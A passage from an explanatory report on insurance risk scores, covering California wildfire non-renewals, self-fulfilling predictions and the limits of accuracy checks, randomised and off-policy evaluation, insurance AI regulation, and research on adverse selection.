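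More expensive insurance should also lower house prices. Mortgage lenders require insurance, so an owner whose house can't be insured can sell only to someone paying cash. If insurance is available, a buyer who expects to pay $3,000 a year more for it than on an identical house elsewhere, and who discounts future costs at 6% a year, should offer up to $50,000 less ($3,000 ÷ 0.06). The actual effect is hard to measure because buyers also avoid places that burn, so a fall in prices after a wave of non-renewals could come from the non-renewals or from the fire that prompted them. The FAIR Plan probably reduces the effect, since a buyer with a fire policy from the plan can still get a mortgage in some cases.

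### Whether withdrawal reflects real risk

Insurers have a strong case that the danger is real. California accounted for 28% of all US homeowners' losses in the year of the Los Angeles fires, according to Insurance Business' *California's fire year drove 28% of all US homeowners losses* (2026). Insurers complain that the state approved rate increases too slowly for premiums to keep up with wildfire risk and, until recently, made them base the catastrophe part of their rates on past losses instead of on models of future fires. A catastrophe model simulates thousands of possible fire seasons and averages the damage, so it can include a fire that has never happened.

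An insurer may refuse to cover a house even when its score is accurate, if the permitted price is too low. Suppose the regulator allows $3,000 for a house whose expected loss is $2,800. By the formula used earlier for drivers, the insurer needs ($2,800 + $25) ÷ 0.75, or $3,767, so it declines. Now suppose the house's true expected loss is only $2,000 and the model has overstated it. The insurer could have covered the house profitably for $2,700, but it still sends the owner the same refusal letter.

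If the regulator raises the limit to $3,800, both owners get an offer, but the misjudged one pays about $1,067 too much. That owner is still better off than before in one way, because the insurer will now see their claims and may find its mistake.

Since January 2025, California has let insurers use catastrophe models and include the cost of reinsurance in their rates, provided they commit to selling more in high-risk areas. Sumagaysay (2026) reports in *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* that the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog found promises of 12,189 new policies in insurers' filings, while insurers had requested or won $571 million in rate increases. Only five of the ten companies asking for increases had promised to sell more, though an insurer may also satisfy the rules by showing that it already writes enough policies in risky areas. The state's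 insurance department called the count incomplete. If the count is right, the promised policies equal less than 2% of the number of FAIR Plan customers.

The FAIR Plan had 4,951 fewer residential policies at the end of October 2026 than at the start, its first monthly fall on record, and the department partly credited its reforms, according to Insurance Journal's *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (2026). But the plan also raised its prices by an average of 29.1% on 15 October. Some of the 17,492 policies that left that month may belong to people who found a better offer, and others to people who could no longer afford the plan and went without insurance, but the count doesn't separate the two groups.

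Low permitted prices cannot fully explain non-renewals, because Utah regulates home insurance prices far more lightly than California and now has a higher non-renewal rate. Current losses don't clearly explain them either. Non-renewals rose in every region in 2024, even though underwriting profits also rose in every region and were positive in three of the four. Insurers may have been reacting to 2023, which was a bad year nearly everywhere, and dropping the riskiest houses would itself have raised profits.

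Hemenway (2026) reports in *With Rates on the Level, ‘Stable’ Personal Lines Move to Growth* that regulators are now looking harder at how insurers make these decisions. Colorado, for example, requires insurers to show that their underwriting doesn't produce unfair results. But a test based on an insurer's own claims data would miss the flat-roofed houses.

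## Measuring whether a score changed the outcome

The insurer that refused flat-roofed houses didn't know how many claims those houses would have made if it had covered them. That number is another counterfactual risk, meaning the loss to expect under a stated premium, intervention or refusal. Every house and every person has several. The flagged house had a 4% chance of a leak without a plumber's visit and a 1% chance with one. The hypothetical driver had a 10% chance of a claim at the average price and an 11.25% chance at the price the score led to, so "this driver's risk" is ambiguous without a stated price.

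Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, write this quantity as

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

Here Y is the outcome, X is what the insurer knows about the person, and Ŷ is the prediction. "Do" means that someone sets the prediction to ŷ. Without it, the formula gives the average outcome among people who happened to receive that prediction, which is all a claims record contains. People with high scores make more claims largely because the model gives high scores to people who were already riskier, so that average doesn't show how much the score itself added to their claims.

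In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin describe a case from Pittsburgh in which a model nearly misled doctors about which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The model predicted which patients would die, and it rated those with asthma as at lower risk than others because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they had done well. The prediction was right for asthmatics in intensive care, but a doctor using it to choose patients for home treatment would have sent home people who needed a hospital bed.

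Zezulka and Genin argue that analysts should predict the outcome under each available option. People with different aims can then use the same numbers. In the earlier example of two patients whom a nurse could help, a manager who wants the fewest readmissions would choose the patient whose risk falls from 25% to 10%. A doctor who puts the sickest first would choose the patient whose risk falls only from 60% to 58%. The manager and the doctor can still agree on all four figures. These predictions are hard to check because each patient either gets the nurse or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

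### Why accuracy checks can mislead

Analysts usually check a model in use for discrimination and calibration. Discrimination here means how well the model ranks people. The common measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to one who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect. A model is calibrated if its predicted percentages match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 10% of the people it scores at 10% have the outcome.

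*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that both checks can fail once someone acts on the scores. In its example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to limit it to patients who are likely to live another six months. It predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps most.

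The following numbers are invented, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of surviving six months | 70% | 50% |
| Survivors when everyone has radiotherapy | 70 | 50 |
| Survivors without radiotherapy | 70 | 30 |
| Treated once the hospital uses the model | Yes | No |
| Survivors once the hospital uses the model | 70 | 30 |

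Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The model ranks patients better because the hospital has widened the gap between the two groups. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model was doing well.

A successful intervention can lower a model's AUC. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 houses for a plumber's visit. Without visits, the flagged houses have a 4% chance of a leak each year and the rest have a 1% chance, which gives an AUC of about 0.6. If the visits cut the flagged houses' risk to 1%, the AUC falls to 0.5, no better than chance, and a manager might scrap a model that was helping to prevent 30 leaks a year.

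An analyst can't interpret a change in the AUC without knowing who got the treatment before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rising AUC means harm if a hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with good prospects. It means benefit if the hospital used to treat no one and now treats those same patients, because the group with good prospects is doing even better.

A calibration check would fail at the cancer hospital, where the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30% did. It would also fail after the plumbers' successful visits. A failed check shows that something has changed, but an analyst still has to find out whether the change was for the better.

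Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after use, it was useless for decisions. Calibration on the old records means that each group's score equals its outcome rate under the old treatment. Calibration on the new records means that the same score equals the group's rate under the new treatment. The two rates are therefore equal, so in each group either the hospital did not change the treatment or the change made no difference to the outcome.

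The proof implies that retraining can leave a harmful policy undetected. Suppose the cancer hospital refits its model to the new records. The model now predicts 70% and 30%, the hospital still treats only the slow-growing tumours, and the predictions keep coming true. The refitted model is performatively stable, as defined earlier, and it passes every check because it leaves the harmful policy in place. An insurer that retrains every year could end up in the same position without its model ever failing a check.

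Overestimates of risk are harder to notice than underestimates, as with the refused flat-roofed houses. Zezulka and Genin point out that if a model labels people as hopeless and they then get no help, their poor outcomes look like proof that the model was right.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting with one yes-or-no characteristic, a treatment that everybody or nobody used to get, and the same mix of patients before and after the model is introduced. Insurers rarely start by treating everyone the same, and a new price changes who buys, so the rule for interpreting the AUC would be unreliable for a motor insurer. The warning about accuracy checks still applies, because one realistic counterexample is enough to show that good accuracy doesn't guarantee a good effect. In their simulations, some harmful models had a steady or rising AUC even when the treatment's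 effects were fairly ordinary.

### Random variation and held-out groups

To estimate a counterfactual risk, an analyst needs similar people whom the insurer treated differently. The most reliable way to get them is to assign the treatment at random. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which only a randomly chosen group of doctors or nurses can see the predictions. Comparing the two groups' patients measures the total effect of the score, which is zero if the staff ignore it.

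An insurer could settle much of the dispute over nH Predict by showing the predicted length of stay to a random half of its care coordinators, hiding it from the other half, and comparing how long patients stayed and how many returned to hospital. This trial would need more patients than one that randomised patients individually, because patients of the same coordinator tend to have similar results. If each coordinator had 50 patients and the correlation between those patients' results was 0.02, it would need about twice as many.

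The size of the trial an insurer needs depends mainly on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that plumbers cut leaks from 4% to 1%, an insurer needs about 420 houses in each group. To detect that a surcharge raises a driver's chance of a claim from 10% to 11.25%, it needs about 9,500 drivers in each. If an inspection cut the yearly chance of a house fire from 0.5% to 0.45%, it would need nearly 300,000 houses in each group, more than many insurers cover.

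A trial also has to follow everyone, including careful drivers who switch to a cheaper insurer because of a surcharge. Researchers can use public records to find deaths among people whom a life or health insurer turned away, but no register exists for minor car damage.

Randomising help is easiest to defend when there isn't enough for everybody, since a lottery is then as fair as most ways of choosing. Randomising prices is harder to defend because US states generally require insurers to charge the same to customers with the same expected loss, and a random surcharge appears to break that rule. A regulator might accept random discounts, but insurers would learn only what happens when prices fall.

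An insurer can test its score by accepting a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally turn away, but refusing people cover at random would be indefensible. Suppose the insurer with the flat-roofed houses covers ten of them, chosen by lot, for a year. Their true risk is 5%, so there is a 60% chance that none leads to a claim. If none does, the insurer will have had three claims in 30 years of cover, and the score will fall from 15% to 10%. That is below the cut-off of 12%, so the error will be corrected.

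A held-out group is a permanent trial. The insurer scores everybody but takes no action on a small random share, and retrains its model on their claims. If it doesn't send the plumber to 100 of the 1,000 flagged houses, it can expect four leaks a year among them instead of one. The owners suffer three avoidable leaks so that the insurer can keep estimating the risk for houses that get no visit. One year's estimate would be poor, because the 100 houses could easily have one leak or eight by chance. The insurer would have to combine several years.

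The ethical objection to a held-out group gets stronger over time. In the first year, nobody knows whether the visits work. After five years of good results, the insurer is letting some customers' kitchens flood to keep its model accurate. It could shrink the group as the evidence grows, or tell customers about the arrangement and pay those who agree to wait for a visit.

### Recording each score

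Insurers already hold years of data collected without experiments. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues asked when an analyst could use such data to learn how predictions affect outcomes. Their method, "predicting from predictions", trains a new model on each person's characteristics and the old model's prediction about them. The analyst can then change that prediction in the new model's input and see how the expected outcome changes.

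The method requires a record of the predictions. The link between characteristics and outcomes in the old data depends partly on the model then in use, so a new model fitted to characteristics alone will mispredict outcomes when the scores change. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that, if outcomes respond linearly to predictions, the extra error grows with the square of the feedback strength and with the average squared gap between the old and new predictions.

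Saved predictions are not always enough to show whether a score changed the outcome. Suppose a motor insurer scores each driver at 5% plus two points for every past claim, and drivers with zero, one and two past claims make new claims at rates of 5%, 8% and 11%. Each past claim may be a sign of carelessness that adds three points to the rate, with the score having no effect. The same rates would result if each past claim added two points and each extra point of score added half a point, perhaps through a surcharge.

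Both explanations fit the record exactly, and more data of the same sort would not show which is right, because drivers with two past claims always get the same score. The explanations differ on what would happen if the insurer gave everyone a score of 5%. Drivers with two past claims would still make claims at a rate of 11% under the first explanation, but the rate would fall to 9% under the second.

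Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations where data can show which explanation is right. The simplest is when the scores include some randomness, which a firm may have added for another reason, such as privacy. If some drivers with two past claims score 8% and others 10% by chance, a one-point difference in their claim rates shows that the second explanation is right.

Rounding can also help show a score's effect. If an insurer rounds a score based on yearly mileage to the nearest whole percentage, two drivers whose mileage differs by 20 miles can get different scores. Their driving is almost identical, so a jump in claims at the rounding point probably comes from the score. It also helps if the model is more complicated than the real relationship. For example, a model may score 41-year-olds above both 40- and 42-year-olds because of a quirk in its training data. If 41-year-olds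 then start to make more claims, ageing is an unlikely cause.

The method assumes that a prediction changes only the outcome of the person it concerns. This assumption may not hold in insurance, because higher prices change who is insured, drivers change their own data by switching off an app, and a family with two cars may respond to a surcharge on one by driving the other more. Insurers also rarely randomise scores, so most would have to rely on steps and quirks, which give evidence only about the people near them.

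The practical obstacle is record-keeping. An insurer would have to store each score with its date, the model version, the price or action that followed and the eventual claims, including for applicants it refused. European data protection law limits how long firms can keep personal data without a good reason. American insurers worry instead that stored scores can become evidence in court. The plaintiffs suing over nH Predict asked for the tool's data, and although the magistrate judge refused, a cautious company might still keep fewer records.

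### Estimating a price rule before using it

Off-policy evaluation goes a step further and estimates how a whole pricing rule would have performed, from data that a different rule produced. Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich (2026), in *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply it to insurance. The basic estimate is

value of new rule = average of [result × (new rule's chance of that price ÷ old rule's chance of that price)]

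The average covers all past customers, and the fraction gives more weight to those who received a price that the new rule would offer often but the old rule offered rarely.

Suppose an insurer randomly quoted each of 1,000 similar customers either $300, with an 80% chance, or $270, with a 20% chance. Of the 800 who saw $300, 320 bought a policy, and of the 200 who saw $270, 100 did. To estimate the revenue from quoting everyone $270, the insurer counts only the 100 buyers at that price and weights each by 1 ÷ 0.2, or five. The result is 100 × $270 × 5 ÷ 1,000, or $135 per customer. The same calculation for $300 gives $120. The insurer can use the same data to evaluate any number of other pricing rules without a new experiment.

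The old pricing rule must have had some chance of quoting each price being evaluated, and the insurer must know that chance. Most insurers don't meet these conditions because their rating plans give each type of customer one price. Small chances also make the estimate unstable. If the old rule had quoted $270 to one customer in 100, each buyer at that price would count 100 times, and the estimate would depend on a handful of people. Günther and colleagues reduce this instability by pooling information from nearby prices, on the assumption that results change smoothly as the price rises. Their method can also estimate results for prices that nobody has charged. In tests on simulated travel insurance, its estimates were much steadier than those from the basic formula.

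Off-policy evaluation is intended here to estimate revenue or profit, and it works best for those. A customer who turns down a quote brings in no revenue, so the insurer knows the revenue from all 1,000 people. It could put claims into the formula instead, to find out whether a higher price makes people riskier, but it would have no claims data for the 580 customers who didn't buy. The estimate would mix any change in how people drive with a change in who chose to buy. An insurer could therefore use off-policy evaluation to learn what price customers will accept long before it learned whether that price changes their risk.

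The legal obstacle to any random price applies here too, along with a second one. Several US states have told insurers not to raise a customer's premium because that customer is unlikely to shop around, and maximising revenue can mean doing that.

### What regulators require

As of early December 2026, the main rules on insurers' models in the EU and the United States focus on accuracy, bias and documentation. None of the rules described here clearly requires an insurer to compare what happens to people with and without its score.

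The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a measurement of whether a score changed the outcome. It classes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, but not AI used for motor or home insurance. Providers of high-risk systems must test for accuracy, examine their data for bias, and build in automatic logging. If a system keeps learning while in use, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. Before first using such a system, insurers must assess how it could harm the people it affects.

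The feedback provision describes the retraining problem fairly well, but it addresses bias, and a surcharge that makes every group of drivers slightly more dangerous isn't biased. The harm assessment is a forecast written by the insurer, so it could be wrong in the same way as the score. The logs would help anyone who wanted to predict outcomes from the predictions themselves. But the Act requires keeping them for a minimum of six months, and a life insurer may wait decades for the outcome.

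The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for this category of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Colorado has the most developed American law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) targets unfair discrimination from insurers' use of outside consumer data and the algorithms that rely on it. It makes company officers attest that they manage the risk continuously, and it gives insurers a reasonable time to fix a discriminatory model. The state's rules first covered life insurers and took effect for private car insurers and health plans in October 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework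 Regulation* (2025). The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires a system for finding and correcting unfair discrimination by race.

Insurers in Colorado must also monitor their models' performance and account for "model drift", according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Drift monitoring has the weakness van Amsterdam and colleagues describe, since it would detect drift after the plumbers' visits but none in the cancer hospital's refitted model.

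More than five years after the law passed, Colorado still hasn't finished the rules that would require quantitative testing. The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would have required life insurers to estimate each applicant's race and ethnicity, then test whether approvals and premiums differed between groups. Those tests would have covered insurers' decisions but not what happened to people afterwards. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the state reissued a bulletin in June 2026 that excuses insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports until it adopts testing rules.

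Other states rely more on guidance. New York's insurance regulator expects managers to oversee the use of outside data and to require documentation and testing of model outputs, according to Orrick's *NYDFS’ Asrow testifies on AI use in underwriting and insurance policies* (2025). JD Supra reports that the NAIC, the commissioners' association, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023 for states to copy. The bulletin suggests that insurers can validate a model by comparing its performance before and after they start using it. At the cancer hospital, that comparison would have shown that the AUC improved and that twenty more patients died.

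In 2026 twelve states took part in an NAIC trial of forms that state examiners can use to question insurers about AI. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* lists the four topics: how much AI the company uses, how it governs that AI, details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them. Under the timetable in the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation*, members were to consider adopting the revised forms in November.

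A separate NAIC proposal covers models that insurers buy from outside firms to price and underwrite home and motor policies. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, vendors could have to document how they validated a model and how it performs, and regulators could ask for fairness tests, change logs and audit trails. Insurers would remain responsible for testing the models they buy. The proposal aims for accuracy and fairness, but a log of when each version of a model came into use is also one of the records needed to study the model's effects.

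Connecticut adopted its version of the model bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024), in 2024. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that the state now proposes to require such testing, along with a way to halt unauthorised AI actions. Repeated testing would catch a model that was getting worse at predicting. It would catch a self-fulfilling score only if insurers also had to test what happened to customers whom the score had affected.

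California's insurance department is asking insurers to describe how they use AI, who oversees it, what outside vendors do and how AI has affected their operations, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will hold a public workshop on 15 December and accept replies until 30 December, then decide whether it needs new safeguards. It could easily ask whether insurers keep each score together with the decision that followed it, because an insurer that discards this year's scores won't be able to measure their effect later.

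## Adverse selection and the evidence for it

Even a complete record of an insurer's risk scores reflects only what the insurer knew. Customers may know things it doesn't, such as that they drive home exhausted after night shifts or that a knee has started to give way. If riskier customers use this knowledge to buy more cover, the insurer faces adverse selection and pays more in claims than its scores predicted.

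### How a pool unravels

George Akerlof explained adverse selection in 1970 with the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car for sale gets worse and buyers offer less. In insurance, the buyers have the hidden knowledge.

Suppose five people each face a possible loss of $10,000, with chances of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Each knows their own chance and will pay up to 1.25 times their expected loss for full cover. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges them all the same price, which just covers the claims it expects.

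| Chance of loss | Expected loss | Most they will pay | Price of $600 | Price of $800 | Price of $900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 | $250 | Leaves | | |
| 4% | $400 | $500 | Leaves | | |
| 6% | $600 | $750 | Stays | Leaves | |
| 8% | $800 | $1,000 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| 10% | $1,000 | $1,250 | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The average expected loss of all five is $600. At that price two people leave, and the remaining three cost $800 each on average. When the price rises to $800, a third person leaves. The last two cost $900 each on average, which both will pay, so the unravelling stops. The three who left would each have bought cover at a price that matched their own risk, and that cover was worth $300 more to them in total than it would have cost the insurer. If people would pay only 1.1 times their expected loss, the person with an 8% risk would leave too, and only the riskiest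 person would stay insured, at $1,000.

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1976 that an insurer can offer both full cover at a high price and cheap cover with a large deductible, the part of a loss the customer pays. Suppose the insurer covers only the 2% and 10% people from the pool. The 10% person values full cover at $250 more than its fair price of $1,000. A policy priced for the 2% person costs two cents per dollar of cover, but each dollar of cover is worth 12.5 cents to the 10% person. The 10% person would gain 10.5 cents per dollar, and so will switch to that policy if it covers more than about $2,380 ($250 ÷ 0.105). The insurer therefore can't offer more cover than that at the lower price, and the safer person must bear about $7,600 of a $10,000 loss.

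In this model, adverse selection leaves low-risk people with limited cover but does not destroy the market. The model also gives a testable prediction that, among people who look identical to the insurer, those who choose more cover will make more claims.

### Harvard's generous health plan

Something close to the five-person story happened at Harvard University. Until 1995 the university paid much of the extra cost of its most generous health plan, which offered the widest choice of doctors. It then switched to paying the same amount whichever plan an employee chose. Two unions, representing about 3,000 of the 10,000 full-time staff, did not accept the change until 1996, so *Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998) could use their members as a comparison group.

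Among employees whose terms changed in 1995, the generous plan's share fell by four percentage points that year, but it barely changed among other employees. The people who left were 46 years old on average, four years younger than those who stayed. The plan lost money, and its insurer raised the premium for 1996 by about 16% after inflation. Families had paid about $500 a year more for this plan than for a cheaper one in 1994, and in 1996 they paid about $2,000 more. Those who left at the end of 1995 had spent 20% less on care than the plan's average that year, while those who stayed had spent 11% more. The plan's share of staff fell from about 20% in 1994 to 8% in 1996, and Harvard closed it the following year.

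Enrollment first fell simply because Harvard had raised what employees paid, but the premium kept rising afterward because of selection. Much of that selection was by age, and Harvard knew its employees' ages but did not vary its contribution accordingly. A rule against using information can therefore cause adverse selection, just as a lack of information can.

Cutler and Reber estimated that losing the plan cost employees the equivalent of 2% to 4% of health insurance spending. The reform also cut Harvard's premiums by 5% to 8%, because insurers competed harder and accepted lower profits. Harvard gained overall, but for society as a whole the lower profits were only a transfer. Cutler and Reber proposed risk adjustment, in which the employer pays more to plans that enrol sicker people.

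A plan that attracts sicker people doesn't always collapse. The Incidental Economist's *Not all adverse selection leads to a death spiral* relays an argument by the economists Roger Feldman and Bryan Dowd that the cheaper plan's members also become sicker on average as people move into it. Suppose the 2% and 4% people from the earlier pool are in a cheap plan and the other three are in a generous one. The plans' average expected losses are $300 and $800, a gap of $500. If the 6% person moves to the cheap plan, the averages rise to $400 and $900. The gap is still $500, so the move gives nobody else a new reason to leave. Actual medical spending is more uneven, with a few people costing far more than the rest, which probably explains why Harvard's gap kept widening.

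### Mandates and subsidies

Harvard's employees mostly moved to other plans, but in the individual market healthy people can drop out altogether. Governments try to keep them in with subsidies and with penalties for being uninsured, known as mandates. Massachusetts introduced both in the mid-2000s. In a 2015 study, Martin Hackmann, Jonathan Kolstad and Amanda Kowalski compared its individual market with those of other states. They found that coverage rose by about 26 percentage points and insurers' average cost per member fell by about 9%, which means the people who joined were healthier than those already insured.

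Amy Finkelstein, Nathaniel Hendren and Mark Shepard studied low-income adults in the same state, where the subsidy dropped abruptly at certain income thresholds. People just above and just below each threshold were otherwise alike. Each $40 added to the monthly premium cut enrolment by about a quarter, and those who left cost the insurer less than those who stayed. But most people were willing to pay less than half of what their own care would cost the insurer. They would have refused even a price that matched their own risk, so adverse selection cannot be the main reason they went without insurance.

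Congress removed the federal penalty for being uninsured, starting in 2019. The Congressional Budget Office had forecast that this would raise premiums in the individual market by about 10%. Yet 11.4 million people signed up through the public marketplaces for 2019, against 11.8 million the year before, and the average price of the benchmark plan fell slightly. Subsidies help explain why the market did not collapse. A subsidised buyer pays a set share of income for the benchmark plan and the government pays the rest, so when sicker members push up the premium, most buyers don't pay the increase and have no reason to leave.

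Congress made the subsidies more generous in 2021, and sign-ups doubled from 12 million that year to about 24 million in 2025. The extra help expired at the end of 2025, after which a single person earning more than about $62,600 had to pay the full premium. The health research group KFF found that insurers requested a median premium increase of 18% for 2026. Insurers attributed about four percentage points of their increases to the expiry, because they expected healthier customers to leave. Other causes, such as costlier drugs, accounted for a larger share. About 23 million people signed up for 2026, roughly a million fewer than the year before. That count overstates how many kept their cover, because it includes people who were enrolled automatically and never paid.

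### Looking for selection among drivers

Car insurers have detailed records, which makes them good for testing whether people who choose more cover make more claims. But it is hard to compare only people who look identical to the insurer. Robert Puelz and Arthur Snow's early study of an insurer in Georgia seemed to find adverse selection. *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance* (Chiappori 1999) explains how such a result can be spurious. If an insurer knows about a driver's past accidents and the researcher doesn't, the researcher will mistake the effect of the insurer's knowledge for evidence that the driver has private information. A model that is too simple can also produce a spurious result. Georges Dionne and co-authors predicted each driver's accidents from facts the insurer already had. When they added these predictions to a model like Puelz and Snow's, the apparent evidence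 of private information disappeared.

Chiappori and Salanie (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, avoided the problem of driving records by studying French drivers with less than three years' experience. One of their methods groups drivers who match on characteristics such as age and type of car, then checks whether those with comprehensive cover have more accidents than those in the same group with the minimum. They found no link between level of cover and accidents. A flaw in the method could hide a real link, but only if the resulting bias cancelled it almost exactly.

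Cohen (2005), in *Asymmetric Information and Learning*, did find that an Israeli insurer's new customers who chose more cover had more accidents, but only if they had been driving for several years. This fits the French result, since beginners may not yet know whether they are bad drivers. Cohen attributed part of experienced drivers' advantage over the new insurer to their not reporting past claims to it. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, also found a positive link in a later French dataset. Cohen and Siegelman reviewed the research and concluded that the link exists in some markets and groups of policies but not in others.

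Even a positive link between cover and accidents would not prove adverse selection, because moral hazard produces the same pattern. Bad drivers may buy more cover, or having more cover may make people drive less carefully. Chiappori describes a French pricing rule that helps to separate the two. Young drivers whose parents had good records could get a discount, and an accident also raised their premiums by less than it did for other young drivers. Moral hazard would therefore lead them to have more accidents than the others, but they had slightly fewer, probably because careful parents tend to have careful children.

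Deductibles distort the comparison too. A driver with a $1,000 deductible won't report a $600 dent but a driver with full cover will, so the fully covered driver files more claims even if both drive equally well.

### Cautious people who buy more cover

Safer people may also buy more insurance, which economists call advantageous selection. For example, someone who always wears a seat belt may also tend to insure against everything. Suppose uninsured people have a 4% chance of a loss, while half of the buyers are cautious people with a 2% chance and the other half know they have a 6% chance. The buyers' average is also 4%, so a researcher comparing the two groups would find no link between cover and risk, even though half of the buyers had acted on private knowledge.

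In 2006, Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry reported on long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and similar help. People who thought they were likely to enter a nursing home were more likely to buy the insurance. People who took preventive health measures or always wore seat belts were also more likely to buy it, but they were less likely to need a nursing home. Overall, buyers were no riskier than non-buyers.

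Hanming Fang, Michael Keane and Dan Silverman found a stronger case in 2008 among older Americans with Medigap, private insurance that covers costs Medicare leaves to patients. Medical spending was about $4,000 lower for people with Medigap than for people without it who faced similar prices. Among people in equally good health, it was about $2,000 higher for those with Medigap. Healthier people were more likely to buy Medigap, and the main reason seemed to be that they scored higher on cognitive tests, while caution mattered much less.

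### Private information and refusals

Most of these tests look only at people who bought insurance. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, argues that they miss the worst damage, because insurers refuse to sell to groups in which adverse selection would be severe. The four largest US health insurers rejected about one in seven applications between 2007 and 2009, before the Affordable Care Act banned the practice. When someone who has had a stroke applies for long-term care insurance, the insurer can see the stroke in medical records, but only the applicant knows whether their children would look after them or whether they will keep up with physiotherapy. If the insurer quoted such applicants a higher price instead of rejecting them, those who accepted would mostly be the ones who expected to need a nursing home.

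Hendren measures this obstacle as an implicit tax. For a person whose chance of a loss is p, let A be the average chance among everyone who is at least as risky. Then

implicit tax at p = [A ÷ (1 − A)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p] − 1

The first bracket is how much a person must give up in a year without a loss to receive one more dollar in a year with one, if the price reflects the average risk of everyone at least as risky as they are. Multiplying by the second bracket divides that amount by what they would give up if the price reflected only their own risk. In the five-person pool, the 8% person shares a price with the 10% person, so A is 9% and the tax is (0.09 ÷ 0.91) × (0.92 ÷ 0.08) − 1, or about 14%. The 6% person faces a tax of about 36%. Insurers can sell some cover if anyone is willing to pay the tax they face, so the lowest tax in the group matters.

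The riskiest person never faces a tax, because nobody riskier shares the price. In Hendren's theory, a market can therefore vanish completely only if some people are almost certain to have a loss. In practice, an insurer won't design a policy for a handful of customers, so Hendren's preferred estimates use the lowest tax among the least risky 80% of people, which would be 14% in the five-person pool.

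Hendren used a long-running US survey that asked older people to estimate their chance, from 0 to 100%, of events such as moving into a nursing home, and recorded what later happened. Hendren sorted people by whether insurers' underwriting guides would have led to a refusal, and tested whether their answers predicted the event better than the facts an insurer could see.

| Insurance | Implicit tax for people insurers would refuse | Implicit tax for people who could buy |
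|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 82% | 16% |
| Disability | 66% | 7% |
| Life | 42% | 35% |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Hendren's explanation is that healthy people are much alike, whereas sick people differ in ways an insurer can't see. Long-term care insurers refused everyone over 80 regardless of health, and healthy people's answers began to contain private information at about that age.

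The evidence is strongest for long-term care, because other research suggests that most 65-year-olds would pay at most about 60% above the fair price. It is weaker for disability insurance, where estimates of what people would pay run from 46% to 109% above the fair price, although Hendren thinks these estimates are too high. In life insurance, the gap between people insurers would refuse and people who could buy may be due to chance.

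These results also cast doubt on how Finkelstein and McGarry explained the long-term care market. Hendren used the same survey questions and found that the answers predicted nursing home use only among people insurers would refuse. On that reading, insurers' refusals rather than cautious buyers keep adverse selection out of the market. A better risk score could reduce refusals if it captured what applicants know, but few medical records show whether an applicant's daughter would move back home to care for them. Where the law bars insurers from using genetic tests, an applicant's result becomes the same kind of private information.

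### When some adverse selection helps

Guy Thomas, a British actuary, objects that economists count the people who leave a pool but give too little weight to how much risk remains insured. His measure, loss coverage, is the share of a population's expected losses that insurance pays for. Suppose 800 people each have a 1% chance of a loss and 200 each have a 4% chance, so that each group has eight expected losses, and insurers charge only enough to pay claims.

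| | Price matches each person's risk | Everyone pays 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk buyers | 400 | 300 |
| Higher-risk buyers | 100 | 150 |
| Total buyers | 500 | 450 |
| Expected losses covered | 8 of 16 (50%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |

Under the single price, fewer people buy insurance and the average buyer is riskier, which is adverse selection. Yet insurance pays for more of the losses, because the 50 extra high-risk buyers have more losses in total than the 100 low-risk people who no longer buy.

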